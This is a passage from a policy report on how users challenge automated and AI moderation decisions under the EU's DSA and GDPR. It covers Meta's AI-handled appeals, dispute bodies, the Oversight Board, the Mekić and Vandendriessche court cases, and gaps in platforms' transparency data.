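It is also unclear who gave up. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, 259 were not toxic by the researchers' measure. Some of these may have come from spammers or people who were not serious. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that others may have come from people who struggled with a form in English, but they collected no demographic data that could settle the question.

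The form would work badly for authors who were restricted by mistake, because it assumes that users have broken a rule and tests whether they understand it and will behave better. The photographer would have to reflect on a photo that broke no rule and promise to act differently. An appeal form for possible false positives should instead let users explain what the platform got wrong.

People are also likely to put less effort into challenging a demotion than a ban. Atreja and colleagues suggest that more users would finish the form on platforms where a ban shuts them out completely. By the same reasoning, an author who can still post but has lost half of an audience of 200 might not spend five minutes on an appeal. In the EU, a platform that used such a form would have to explain how it met its duty to keep complaints easy.

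In the experiment's pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, even though the ban message gave the reason. The researchers then had users begin the form by copying the reason from that message. In 4 of the pilot's 88 cases the message gave no reason, so they changed the system to send such appeals straight to moderators.

### Automated appeals on Instagram and TikTok

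Carolina Are (2024), in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, interviewed 12 marginalised creators who had tried to recover posts or accounts through Instagram's and TikTok's automated appeals. They were in the UK, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the US, and their fields included activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQIA+ self-expression.

The creators found the appeals opaque and unfair, and transgender people and sex workers faced particularly serious barriers. Are uses the phrase "algorithmic cop, jury and judge" for a process in which the same kind of system finds the violation, decides the case and hears the appeal. She also found that gaps in the process left room for discrimination, fraud and scams.

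Are's interviews with twelve people who had lost posts or whole accounts help show how appeals fail, and for whom. They cannot show how often appeals fail, because the group is small and includes only people whom platforms had already acted against. These people at least knew that something had happened. An author whose posts have only dropped in the ranking may not know, and so may never get far enough to meet these barriers.

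### Complaints about AI-handled appeals at Meta

In 2026, Meta faced complaints that its systems wrongly banned accounts and then rejected the appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in July. The investigation covered Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

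If that was all Meta told her about her options, its reply did not meet Article 20 of the DSA. The DSA protects users in Portugal, and it requires a platform that rejects a complaint to tell the user about dispute bodies and other possible remedies.

Athenia Rodney's case shows why a reviewer may need to see more than the post. Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when hackers seized her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would have confirmed the violation, because Meta's mistake was about who had posted it. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

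More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In September, a Toronto woman said Meta had permanently closed her accounts without warning and she could ask only AI chatbots for help, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). According to the headline of TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’*, Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal. In the EU, Article 12 of the DSA would have entitled her to a way to contact Meta that did not rely solely on automated tools.

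Meta denied that AI was worse at moderation than people. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, repeated the company's figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. He said Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had raised.

If so, the five cases are poor evidence against the new language models. But Roberts's answer is about who banned the accounts, and the users were also complaining about who heard their appeals. An error rate for first decisions does not measure how many mistakes an appeal would correct. According to Constantin, Meta had said in March that it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. Its announcement kept a key role for people in appeals against disabled accounts, but that does not necessarily mean a person decides each one.

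Users usually can't check whether a person read their appeal. A quick refusal in standard wording suggests automation, but a hurried employee could send the same text. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose the use of automation in the original decision, but Article 20 doesn't require the same in replies to complaints. Platforms could state in each reply whether a person examined the post and the author's evidence.

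Publicity gives prominent users another route to review. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that in autumn 2026 Meta restricted Brazilian President Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time blamed errors in its systems. TSPA notes that platforms commonly recheck decisions that attract public attention. Such attention also helped Rodney, but this route is little use to an author with a small audience whose demotion nobody else can see.

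The Oversight Board had also raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans in June, as Bell reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026).

### The European Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta under the DSA in April 2024. On 24 October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

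Meta offered changes, and the European Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. Users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to comply.

These changes address a real fault. The photographer could write "this is a mushroom" and attach a second photo from another angle. Someone in Rodney's position could attach proof of identity and evidence of the hack. An author who quoted a slur to condemn it could use the text box to say so.

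The commitments do not specify what happens to this material after the user submits it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), questions whether a text box and attachments will be enough to overturn wrongful bans, since Meta appears to use automation for complaints as well as for moderation. Martha Dimitratou, founder of Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence and what part automation plays. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

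Her organisation documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. The account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. People who contact such an organisation have usually failed elsewhere first, so their experience is weak evidence of how often appeals at Meta succeed overall.

The commitments help Meta meet its duty under Article 20 to let users submit complaints with evidence, but they do not settle whether Meta meets the separate duty of human supervision. If only a language model read the text box and the three files, users would have a better form but still would not get the review that the law requires.

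The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complied with all the relevant rules, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has none open on Meta's moderation or complaint system. But The Brussels Times reports that the Commission is still investigating the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms. That inquiry is more closely related to silent suppression than the complaint form is.

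### How many mistakes appeals can correct

The invented platform described earlier wrongly restricts 495,000 posts. If authors never appeal without a notice, appeals correct none of these mistakes. If notices lead 5% of the authors to appeal, reviewers receive 24,750 appeals against mistakes. Reviewers who repeat the original error in 80% of these cases restore 4,950 posts, while reviewers who repeat it in 20% restore 19,800.

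The number of restored posts is the number of mistakes times the share of authors who appeal times the share of appealed mistakes that the reviewer recognises. The table applies this formula to higher rates of appeal.

| Share of wrongly restricted authors who appeal | Restored if the reviewer repeats 80% of errors | Restored if the reviewer repeats 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no notice) | 0 | 0 |
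| 5% | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| 20% | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| 50% | 49,500 | 198,000 |

A more independent reviewer restores four times as many posts at any rate of appeal. But at a 5% rate, even that reviewer leaves 475,200 mistakes uncorrected, and a perfect one would leave 470,250. Raising the rate to 20% with the poor reviewer restores the same number of posts as improving the reviewer at 5%. A platform that wants to correct most of its mistakes needs both more appeals and a better reviewer, and judging by the table, even that may not be enough.

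A second opinion from a similar model is not enough to make an appeal independent. Gomez, Machado and colleagues compared retrained classifiers and found that any two gave the same verdict on about 92% of texts. That figure includes both right and wrong verdicts, and the classifiers may agree less often on mistakes. Still, a second version trained on the same examples is likely to repeat many of the first one's errors. A person with new evidence from the text's author is more likely to catch them.

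Reviewers can also err by granting appeals that should fail. If 5% of the 900,000 correctly restricted authors appealed too, there would be 45,000 such appeals. A reviewer who granted every appeal would never uphold a mistaken restriction, but would put all 45,000 rule-breaking posts back into circulation. Reviewers therefore need to judge posts independently and accurately, and a high reversal rate alone can't prove that they do.

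Platforms can use successful appeals to find other posts they wrongly restricted. Suppose that 2% of the wrongly restricted posts, or 9,900, quote a slur to condemn it. If 5% of their authors appealed, reviewers would see 495 of these posts, and the better reviewer would restore 396. If the platform noticed what the restored posts had in common, it could search its records for similar ones and have people review the other 9,504, whose authors either never appealed or lost their appeals.

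## Review by dispute bodies, the Oversight Board and courts

An author who can't resolve a complaint with the platform can ask an outside body to review the decision. In the EU this can be a certified dispute body or a court, and users of Meta's apps can also try the Oversight Board. Courts have so far examined reduced reach most closely. In the two leading cases, the claimants won only over restrictions that the platform admitted.

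| | Dispute body | Oversight Board | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People and organisations in the EU | Users of Meta's apps, but the Board chooses its cases | Anyone with a legal claim |
| Cost to the user | Nothing or a nominal fee | Nothing | Court fees, often a lawyer, and a risk of paying the other side's costs |
| Time | Normally up to 90 days | Months | Months or years |
| Force | The platform can reject the decision | Meta has promised to follow rulings on posts, but recommendations are advisory | Binding, with penalties for disobedience |
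| Reduced reach | Within the law's scope, but missing from one leading body's list of disputes | Not open to users' appeals | Possible, if the claimant can prove it |

### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a platform's decision to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified. They can challenge the same decisions as in an internal appeal, including restrictions on visibility, and do not have to finish an internal appeal first. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

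Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It is independent of the platforms but started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

Appeals Centre Europe's caseload has grown quickly. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025, about 1,000 a month. Euronews (2026) reports that it received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, about 2,000 a month. About a third of the disputes in the first period fell within its scope. By the end of August 2025, it had decided more than 1,500 of those and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of the cases it decided.

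Platforms were not necessarily wrong in three-quarters of cases. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* explains that the centre often ruled for the user by default when a platform sent no information about a post or account. In a hypothetical example, if 300 of 400 decisions went against the platform and 150 of those were defaults, the centre would have found a mistake in 150 of the 250 cases it could examine, or 60%.

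YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content in the first reporting period, and the centre decided only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. In its next report, the centre complained that the share of cases in which it received the content had stopped rising. Platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts.

Dispute bodies together overturned 52% of the more than 1,800 cases they reviewed, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Over the same period, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own appeal systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of these, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents that total as a success for users. Dispute bodies reviewed about one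 case for every 90,000 internal appeals. Their higher reversal rate is hard to interpret because it may include default rulings and because people with strong cases are probably more likely to persist.

Users who win their disputes may still get no remedy. RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the centre's decisions that it had responded to. Platforms have been even less willing to remove posts. In the year to March 2026, the centre ruled on 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. But according to RTÉ, the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which a platform had followed its decisions on harmful content, and platforms still did not consistently report what they had done.

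The centre probably handled few, if any, disputes about demotion. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the types of dispute the centre accepted that year: removed posts, removed pages or groups, suspended accounts, and posts that a platform had left up although they might break its rules. The list does not include reduced reach, and none of the totals above counts it separately.

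Adding demotion to the list would help only some authors. A dispute body can judge a removed post from a screenshot, but to review a demotion it also needs evidence that the platform lowered the post's score. If the platform sent nothing and the body ruled for the author by default, the platform could reply that there was no restriction to lift. Authors with a statement of reasons would not have this problem, because the platform would already have admitted the demotion.

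### The Oversight Board's first account case

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board over posts that Meta removed or left up, but not yet over disabled accounts. Meta itself referred the Board's first account case. The Board's decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta permanently disabled in 2025 after two posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because it considered the threats credible and severe.

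The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached that outcome. Meta reviewed the two threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate her complaints twice. The company had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. The Board doubted that this would deter people who break rules in ordinary posts.

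Users also could not reliably find out which penalties to expect. On one Meta page, the threshold for a possible 30-day ban on creating content was five strikes, while on another it was ten. Meta did not publish the full range of restrictions for Instagram. Meta can also remove accounts from recommendations for repeat violations, so unclear strike rules leave users unsure when their reach might be reduced. Board member Michael McConnell adds that the difference between "severe" and "egregious" violations was unclear (*Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*).

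The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many came from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, could not appeal, or lost an appeal within moments of submitting it. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal, but they are consistent with the complaints it has received since 2020.

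In response, the Board set out good practices for all platforms:

- Notice: platforms should tell users about a warning or penalty when they impose it, in a language the user understands. The notice should name the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal.
- Use of AI: platforms should disclose what part automation played in reviewing the user's posts or behaviour and in imposing the penalty.
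- Records: users should be able to see their past violations and pending appeals, even after losing the account.
- Appeals: users should be able to give written reasons, perhaps with a tag such as "it's satire", and platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases.

The Board added that an appeal is ineffective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. It wrote these practices mainly for disabled accounts, but a platform could apply all of them to demotions.

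Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, but it expects to issue some in future account cases. SMEX, a digital-rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, welcomed the decision but acknowledged that the Board's decisions may not be binding.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Courts can force a platform to act, and the first successful claims over reduced reach relied largely on the GDPR, which is older than the DSA. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, including records of how a platform has treated their accounts. Three of its articles matter here:

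- Article 13 requires a company that collects people's data to tell them if software alone makes significant decisions about them. It must also explain the logic involved and the likely consequences.
- Article 15 lets people request a copy of their data, along with the same information about automated decisions. They do not have to give a reason, and the company normally has a month to reply.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make them if, for example, they are necessary for a contract with that person. But the person must then be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

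Article 15 is especially useful against silent suppression because people can use it before they know of any restriction.

### Mekić v. X

X hid Mekić's account from search after his post of 11 October 2023. He requested his data two days later, and on 15 October he asked whether X had made an automated decision, how the system worked and how he could challenge it.

X's explanations changed over the following months:

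- On 14 November 2023, it answered the data request by referring him to its privacy policy. A separate email explained that X's systems scan posts for child sexual exploitation and "may restrict" their reach, without confirming that this had happened to him.
- On 12 January 2024, after he had sued, X named the post and denied that a tip from outside had caused the restriction.
- In court, X argued that the decision was not really automated, because people had set the system's parameters. It refused to disclose more on the ground that this would reveal trade secrets.

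X also changed its account of the November email. It first presented the email as part of its answer to the data request, then told the judge at the hearing that the email concerned a separate complaint.

In the GDPR case, the Rechtbank Amsterdam ruled for Mekić on 4 July 2024. It rejected X's argument about the parameters because, although people had designed the system, nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict his account. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant information.

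The judge found the effect on Mekić significant because he used the account to promote himself professionally. X's suspicion could also have led to a report to a US child-protection organisation and trouble entering the country, although there was not enough evidence that X had made one. X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, so that he could object.

The ruling does not stop X from restricting an account while it checks a post. X was at fault for failing to inform Mekić. He had no right to see the algorithm, but X had to give him the records about him in Guano, its chronological log of every action taken on an account. It also had to disclose any labels and reputation scores. X denied using these, but Mekić's screenshots of labelled accounts convinced the judge otherwise.

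Mekić's request for data about "blacklists" was less successful. X denied having any, and the judge did not accept press reports and the shadow ban itself as proof that he was on one. An access request can therefore fail if the platform denies that a record exists and the user cannot prove that it does.

In the separate case under the DSA, decided a day later, the court held that excluding an account from search requires a statement of reasons. X's messages to Mekić had not met this standard. The judge did not order X to send a proper statement, because Mekić had learned the reasons during the proceedings.

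The court also found that X had breached its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber. X relied on a term that let it limit its service as it saw fit, but the judge considered the term unfair to consumers and therefore not binding. Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for, a share of his subscription fee for the days when X hid him. Leerssen points out that the ruling left open whether users who pay nothing can claim damages, and whether a missing notice justifies damages even if the restriction was correct.

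X had a month to hand over the data or pay €4,000 a day. In August 2024 it offered some information on condition that Mekić sign a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything possible. The court refused in March 2025 because X could have complied but chose to provide only limited information, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. Mekić had told X that he would not collect the penalties for the time being, which probably reduced the pressure to comply.

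By the time the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, the user had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The judges asked what concrete harm would come from disclosing each type of information that X had blacked out. X argued that revealing its labels would help people evade its systems. ICTRecht reports that this general risk was not enough to justify hiding the labels on adult content, and that X also failed to justify hiding its advertising and spam labels.

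The judges let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. Exact times might show bot operators how quickly X's systems respond, and the judges considered the date enough for Mekić's purposes. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos had argued that Guano records reveal the results of moderation and give no direct insight into its logic, which weakens the argument for secrecy.

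In answers to parliament, the Dutch state secretary for justice described the ruling as an application of existing law and left enforcement to the parties (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). The Dutch consumer and market regulator had already rejected Mekić's request to act against X. The regulator can decline to intervene in a dispute because a lawsuit is pending, so a user who sues may lose the chance of its help.

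### Vandendriessche v. Meta

In February 2021, Meta reduced the reach of the Facebook page of Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament for the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang. His posts reached an average of 54,376 people in January but only 2,682 in March. *Shadowbanning Unveiled* (Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert, 2024) provides English translations of the two rulings by the Ghent Court of Appeal.

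Meta notified Vandendriessche when it imposed this restriction, but gave no reason beyond "repeated violations of the community guidelines", which the court considered too vague. Despite the notice, the court used the term "shadow ban", by which it meant any measure that reduces the unpaid reach of posts on a page.

In its judgment of 3 June 2024, the court applied the GDPR in five steps:

1. Meta claimed that a person had made the final decision on every sanction against Vandendriessche, but it could prove this for only one, the removal of a photo. The court concluded that software alone had reduced his reach.
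2. The reduction affected him significantly, because Facebook is a very important way for a politician to reach the public.
3. Meta was allowed to automate the decision, because it had to enforce its rules in order to perform its contract with him.
4. Meta had to let him contest the decision and have a person review it. He had no such option for the shadow ban, so Meta breached Article 22.
5. Meta's privacy policy did not tell users about its automated decisions, their logic or their consequences. This breached Article 13.

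In the second step, the court treated the reduction in reach as more serious than the removal of individual posts, although platforms usually assume the opposite. The court's view makes sense here because the reduction affected everything on the page for more than ten months.

The fifth step is easier to dispute. The court held that Meta must disclose every kind of automated decision, so it found the removals of Vandendriessche's posts unlawful too. But Article 13 refers to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, and the court had just held that Article 22 did not cover the removals.

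Several of the removed posts had broken Meta's rules, including images of people in blackface and a photo of a Nazi book burning that Vandendriessche had posted eight times without comment. He still won because Meta had not followed the required procedure. The court did not order Meta to restore the posts, since restoring them was mostly impossible for technical reasons and they were years out of date.

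Separately from the GDPR issues, the court found that Meta had acted in bad faith. Meta imposed the restriction more than six months after the last posts it cited and never justified the restriction's length. It also let Vandendriessche pay to promote posts while limiting their unpaid reach, which gave the impression that it chose only sanctions that cost it nothing. Meta argued that fully explaining its strike system would help users plan violations, but the judges were not persuaded.

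Vandendriessche claimed €91,696.20. The court awarded him €27,279.03, of which €26,779.03 was for advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers and €500 was for harm to his reputation from two unjustified warnings. It added that its finding of bad faith did not automatically extend to other cases in which users break Facebook's rules.

He lost on whether the restriction had continued after 2021. Meta claimed to have lifted it at the end of that year, but his average reach never returned to its old level:

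| Period | Average number of people reached per post |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 89,345 |
| March to December 2021 | 4,614 |
| 2022 | 24,284 |
| January to August 2023 | 21,199 |

In a provisional ruling in October 2022, the court had accepted his low reach as sufficient proof that Meta was still restricting the page. It ordered Meta to suspend the restriction or pay €1,000 an hour. After hearing the full case, the court no longer considered this proof sufficient, because Meta had reduced the amount of political content in everyone's feeds in early 2021, which could also explain the low reach.

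To test this explanation, Vandendriessche needed a comparison group, as do researchers who audit a platform from outside. He could have shown how other politicians' reach had changed since 2020, but he provided figures for only four of them, and only for late 2023. The court refused to appoint an expert or order Meta to hand over the missing data because he had not shown that a continuing ban was plausible enough.

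### Why few users can follow these claimants

Courts in two countries have held that an automated reduction in reach can affect a person significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Amsterdam rulings, a platform also cannot refuse access to its records with a general claim of trade secrecy. But neither court held that every demotion is significant. Both stressed the claimant's profession, so a hobbyist who loses half of an audience of 200 would have a weaker case. Such a user would do better to rely on the DSA's duty to give reasons, which does not depend on how much the restriction affects them.

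A platform might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each restriction. Under the Amsterdam court's test, that approval would not be enough if the employee did not consider the relevant information. The same test would apply to a language-model moderator, although neither case involved one.

Both claimants had unusual help in discovering and proving what had happened. Mekić's followers searched for him, and he was writing a doctoral thesis on automated decision-making. Vandendriessche had a notice from Meta, detailed statistics for his page and a team of lawyers. Even so, each failed to prove a further restriction that the platform denied. An author whose posts have only dropped in the ranking may have no evidence beyond that drop.

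The money at stake rarely justifies the effort. Mekić won $1.87 and the €456.81 he had spent on the GDPR case, and reaching the April 2026 ruling took him two and a half years. Vandendriessche recovered much more because he had spent much more on advertisements. The court listed his costs at about €6,900 and made him bear a quarter of both sides' costs.

A request under Article 15 is a cheaper way to start, and anyone in the EU can send one, even if they don't suspect a restriction. If X answered these requests as the appeal court required, users could find hidden restrictions in the log and then take them to a dispute body or a court. But few people are likely to think of asking, and Mekić needed two court rulings to get a full answer. X offers users an archive of their data, but the judge found in 2024 that it seemed to cover what users had done on X, not what X had done with their data.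 If X added the moderation log to that archive, users could check for restrictions without suing.

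## Public reporting and oversight of language-model moderators

Appeals and lawsuits deal with one decision at a time, but a language model can repeat the same mistake across millions of posts. Outsiders can find such patterns only if platforms publish reliable figures about all their decisions. Platforms in the EU now have to publish a lot of data, but their figures are often inconsistent and do not separate language models from other software. An independent check of a random sample of decisions would cost little and reveal far more than a count of successful appeals.

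### What platforms publish

Many platforms publish voluntary transparency reports, such as the one in which Meta estimates its precision, and each company chooses what to measure. The DSA also requires regular reports with prescribed contents and a public database of individual decisions.

Platforms must publish a moderation report at least once a year, or every six months if they are among the largest. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The largest platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year.

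Platforms must also send each statement of reasons to the European Commission's database, without personal data. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database leaves out the posts. A researcher can learn that a platform demoted a video for hate speech, but cannot watch the video to see whether it was hateful. Individual records stay searchable for six months and downloadable for 18. After that, only totals remain public.

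The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that platforms fill in. These are the most relevant to automated suppression:

| Field | What the platform can enter | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on visibility | Removal, disabled access, demotion, age restriction, limited interaction, a label, or "other" with a description | Whether the platform excluded the post from search or from recommendations, since neither has its own option |
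| Automated detection | Yes or no | What kind of system found the post |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated | Whether a classifier or a language model decided, and what a person contributed to a "partially" automated decision |
| Facts relied on | Up to 5,000 characters of text | Anything the platform leaves out |
| Language of the post | A language code, but the field is optional | The language, if the platform enters nothing |

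A platform could therefore replace its classifiers with language models without changing any of its entries.

In early September 2026, the European Commission's overview counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. The platforms described the decisions in 43% of them, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. The total includes statements from online shops, and unsafe or prohibited products were the second most common type of violation. The 43% therefore doesn't measure how much speech is restricted by software alone.

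The overview gives no total for demotions, but platforms reported them less often than disabled access, removal and "other restriction", the three most common measures. Platforms may have reported some cases of reduced reach as "other restriction". X, for example, could have reported Mekić's exclusion from search under that category or as a demotion.

### Gaps and contradictions

A platform's report and its statements in the database should agree because they describe the same decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standardised reports from eight large platforms with the 630 million statements those platforms filed for the same six months. The table shows how many decisions the platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

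| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

X reported 20.9 million such decisions, but the researchers list no matching statements. Nobody outside the platform can tell whether X failed to notify the affected users, notified them but didn't file the copies, or filed the copies under another heading.

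The records on automation are no better. Facebook and Instagram reported using automated moderation extensively but classified none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as not automated, although it acted on posts almost instantly. If these platforms still report this way, the Commission's 43% figure leaves out many decisions that software made alone.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) had already found X's entries implausible in *When Transparency Falls Short*, a study of 1.58 billion statements from 2024. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions, with no delay, and that most concerned synthetic media, which is hard to detect by hand. Its entries were much the same in late 2023, when X hid Mekić's account. The Amsterdam court found that no person had taken part in that decision.

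Some records also arrive too late to be very useful. In the second half of 2025, decisions took a median of 31 days to appear in the database for X and 18 days for TikTok, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed almost immediately. A regulator watching for a wave of wrongful restrictions before an election might not see it until after the vote.

Platforms often choose the vaguest category. Tessa and colleagues found that the catch-all "scope of platform service" accounted for an average of 43% of a platform's statements in late 2023 and 41% a year later. The Commission has since renamed it "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and in September 2026 it was still the most common category. Platforms are not solely to blame. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* found that the categories overlap and suit some services poorly.

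LinkedIn's statements rose sharply in September 2024. Because the entries used the specific category for harm to elections, Tessa and colleagues could work out that LinkedIn had acted against comments containing election misinformation about 45 days after users posted them. They could not explain most of the peaks in other platforms' statements. Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that, despite its faults, the database may let more people take part in overseeing platforms.

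### Accuracy figures that are hard to compare

The standardised reports also include platforms' own estimates of how well their automated moderation works. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
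| YouTube (without advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. Because most posts break no rule, the invented platform described earlier would score 99.4% even though 35% of its restrictions are wrong. Precision, the share of restrictions that are correct, is much more useful to authors.

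Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define accuracy, so two platforms can report the same number for different things. The recall YouTube reported would mean that its systems missed more than 99% of violations, so the company may be measuring something else. X reported near-perfect precision for its automated systems, but reported to the DSA Transparency Database that it hardly used any.

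Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, which hides differences between groups such as Dutch and French speakers in Belgium. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Even a complete breakdown would omit Arabic and other languages that are not official EU languages. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Meta documents on a system for detecting terrorist content, which wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed much of the Arabic content on Facebook.

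### Why a low reversal rate proves little

Platforms often publish how many decisions they reversed on appeal. On the invented platform, 495,000 of 1,395,000 restrictions are wrong. If users appeal 5% of these wrong restrictions, poor reviewers reverse only 4,950 of them. The platform can then truthfully report that it reversed only 0.35% of its restrictions, although 35% are wrong.

The reversal rate can also make a good appeal system look worse than a bad one:

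| Invented platform | Posts restored | Restrictions reversed | Restrictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifies nobody | 0 | 0% | 35% |
| Notifies authors, poor reviewers | 4,950 | 0.35% | 35% |
| Notifies authors, better reviewers | 19,800 | 1.4% | 35% |

The platform that doesn't notify users appears to make no mistakes. The platform with better reviewers appears to make four times as many mistakes as the one with poor reviewers because it admits more of them.

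Successful appeals can show the minimum number of mistakes a platform has made. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, give the example of a platform that aims for no more than 3% of its removals to be wrong. If it makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, at least 4.7% were wrong and it has missed its target. This holds regardless of who chose to appeal. Even if the platform granted some appeals for other reasons, such as goodwill, it would still have missed its target unless these made up more than about 36% of the reversals.

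A low reversal rate does not show that a platform meets its error target. The invented platform's reversal rate of 0.35% is well below the 3% target, but its true error rate is more than ten times the target. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work is theoretical, note that the DSA does not require platforms to declare a target in advance. Without a declared target, outsiders have nothing to compare the reversal rate with.

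Reversals are most informative when a platform breaks them down by rule or by repeated post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A human reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a list of banned images, and Meta's software then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. The removals would have been a tiny part of Meta's overall figures, but the reversal rate for this one image pointed clearly to a mistake.

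### Checking a random sample

An independent auditor can estimate a platform's precision without waiting for appeals. On the invented platform, the auditor would draw 1,000 of the 1,395,000 restrictions at random and have qualified reviewers judge each post. About 355 would be wrong. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.355 × 0.645 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points. The estimate would therefore usually fall between 32% and 39%, close to the truth and a hundred times the reversal rate. At five minutes a post, the check would take about 83 hours. A platform ten times as large would need almost no more, because the margin depends mainly on the size of the sample.

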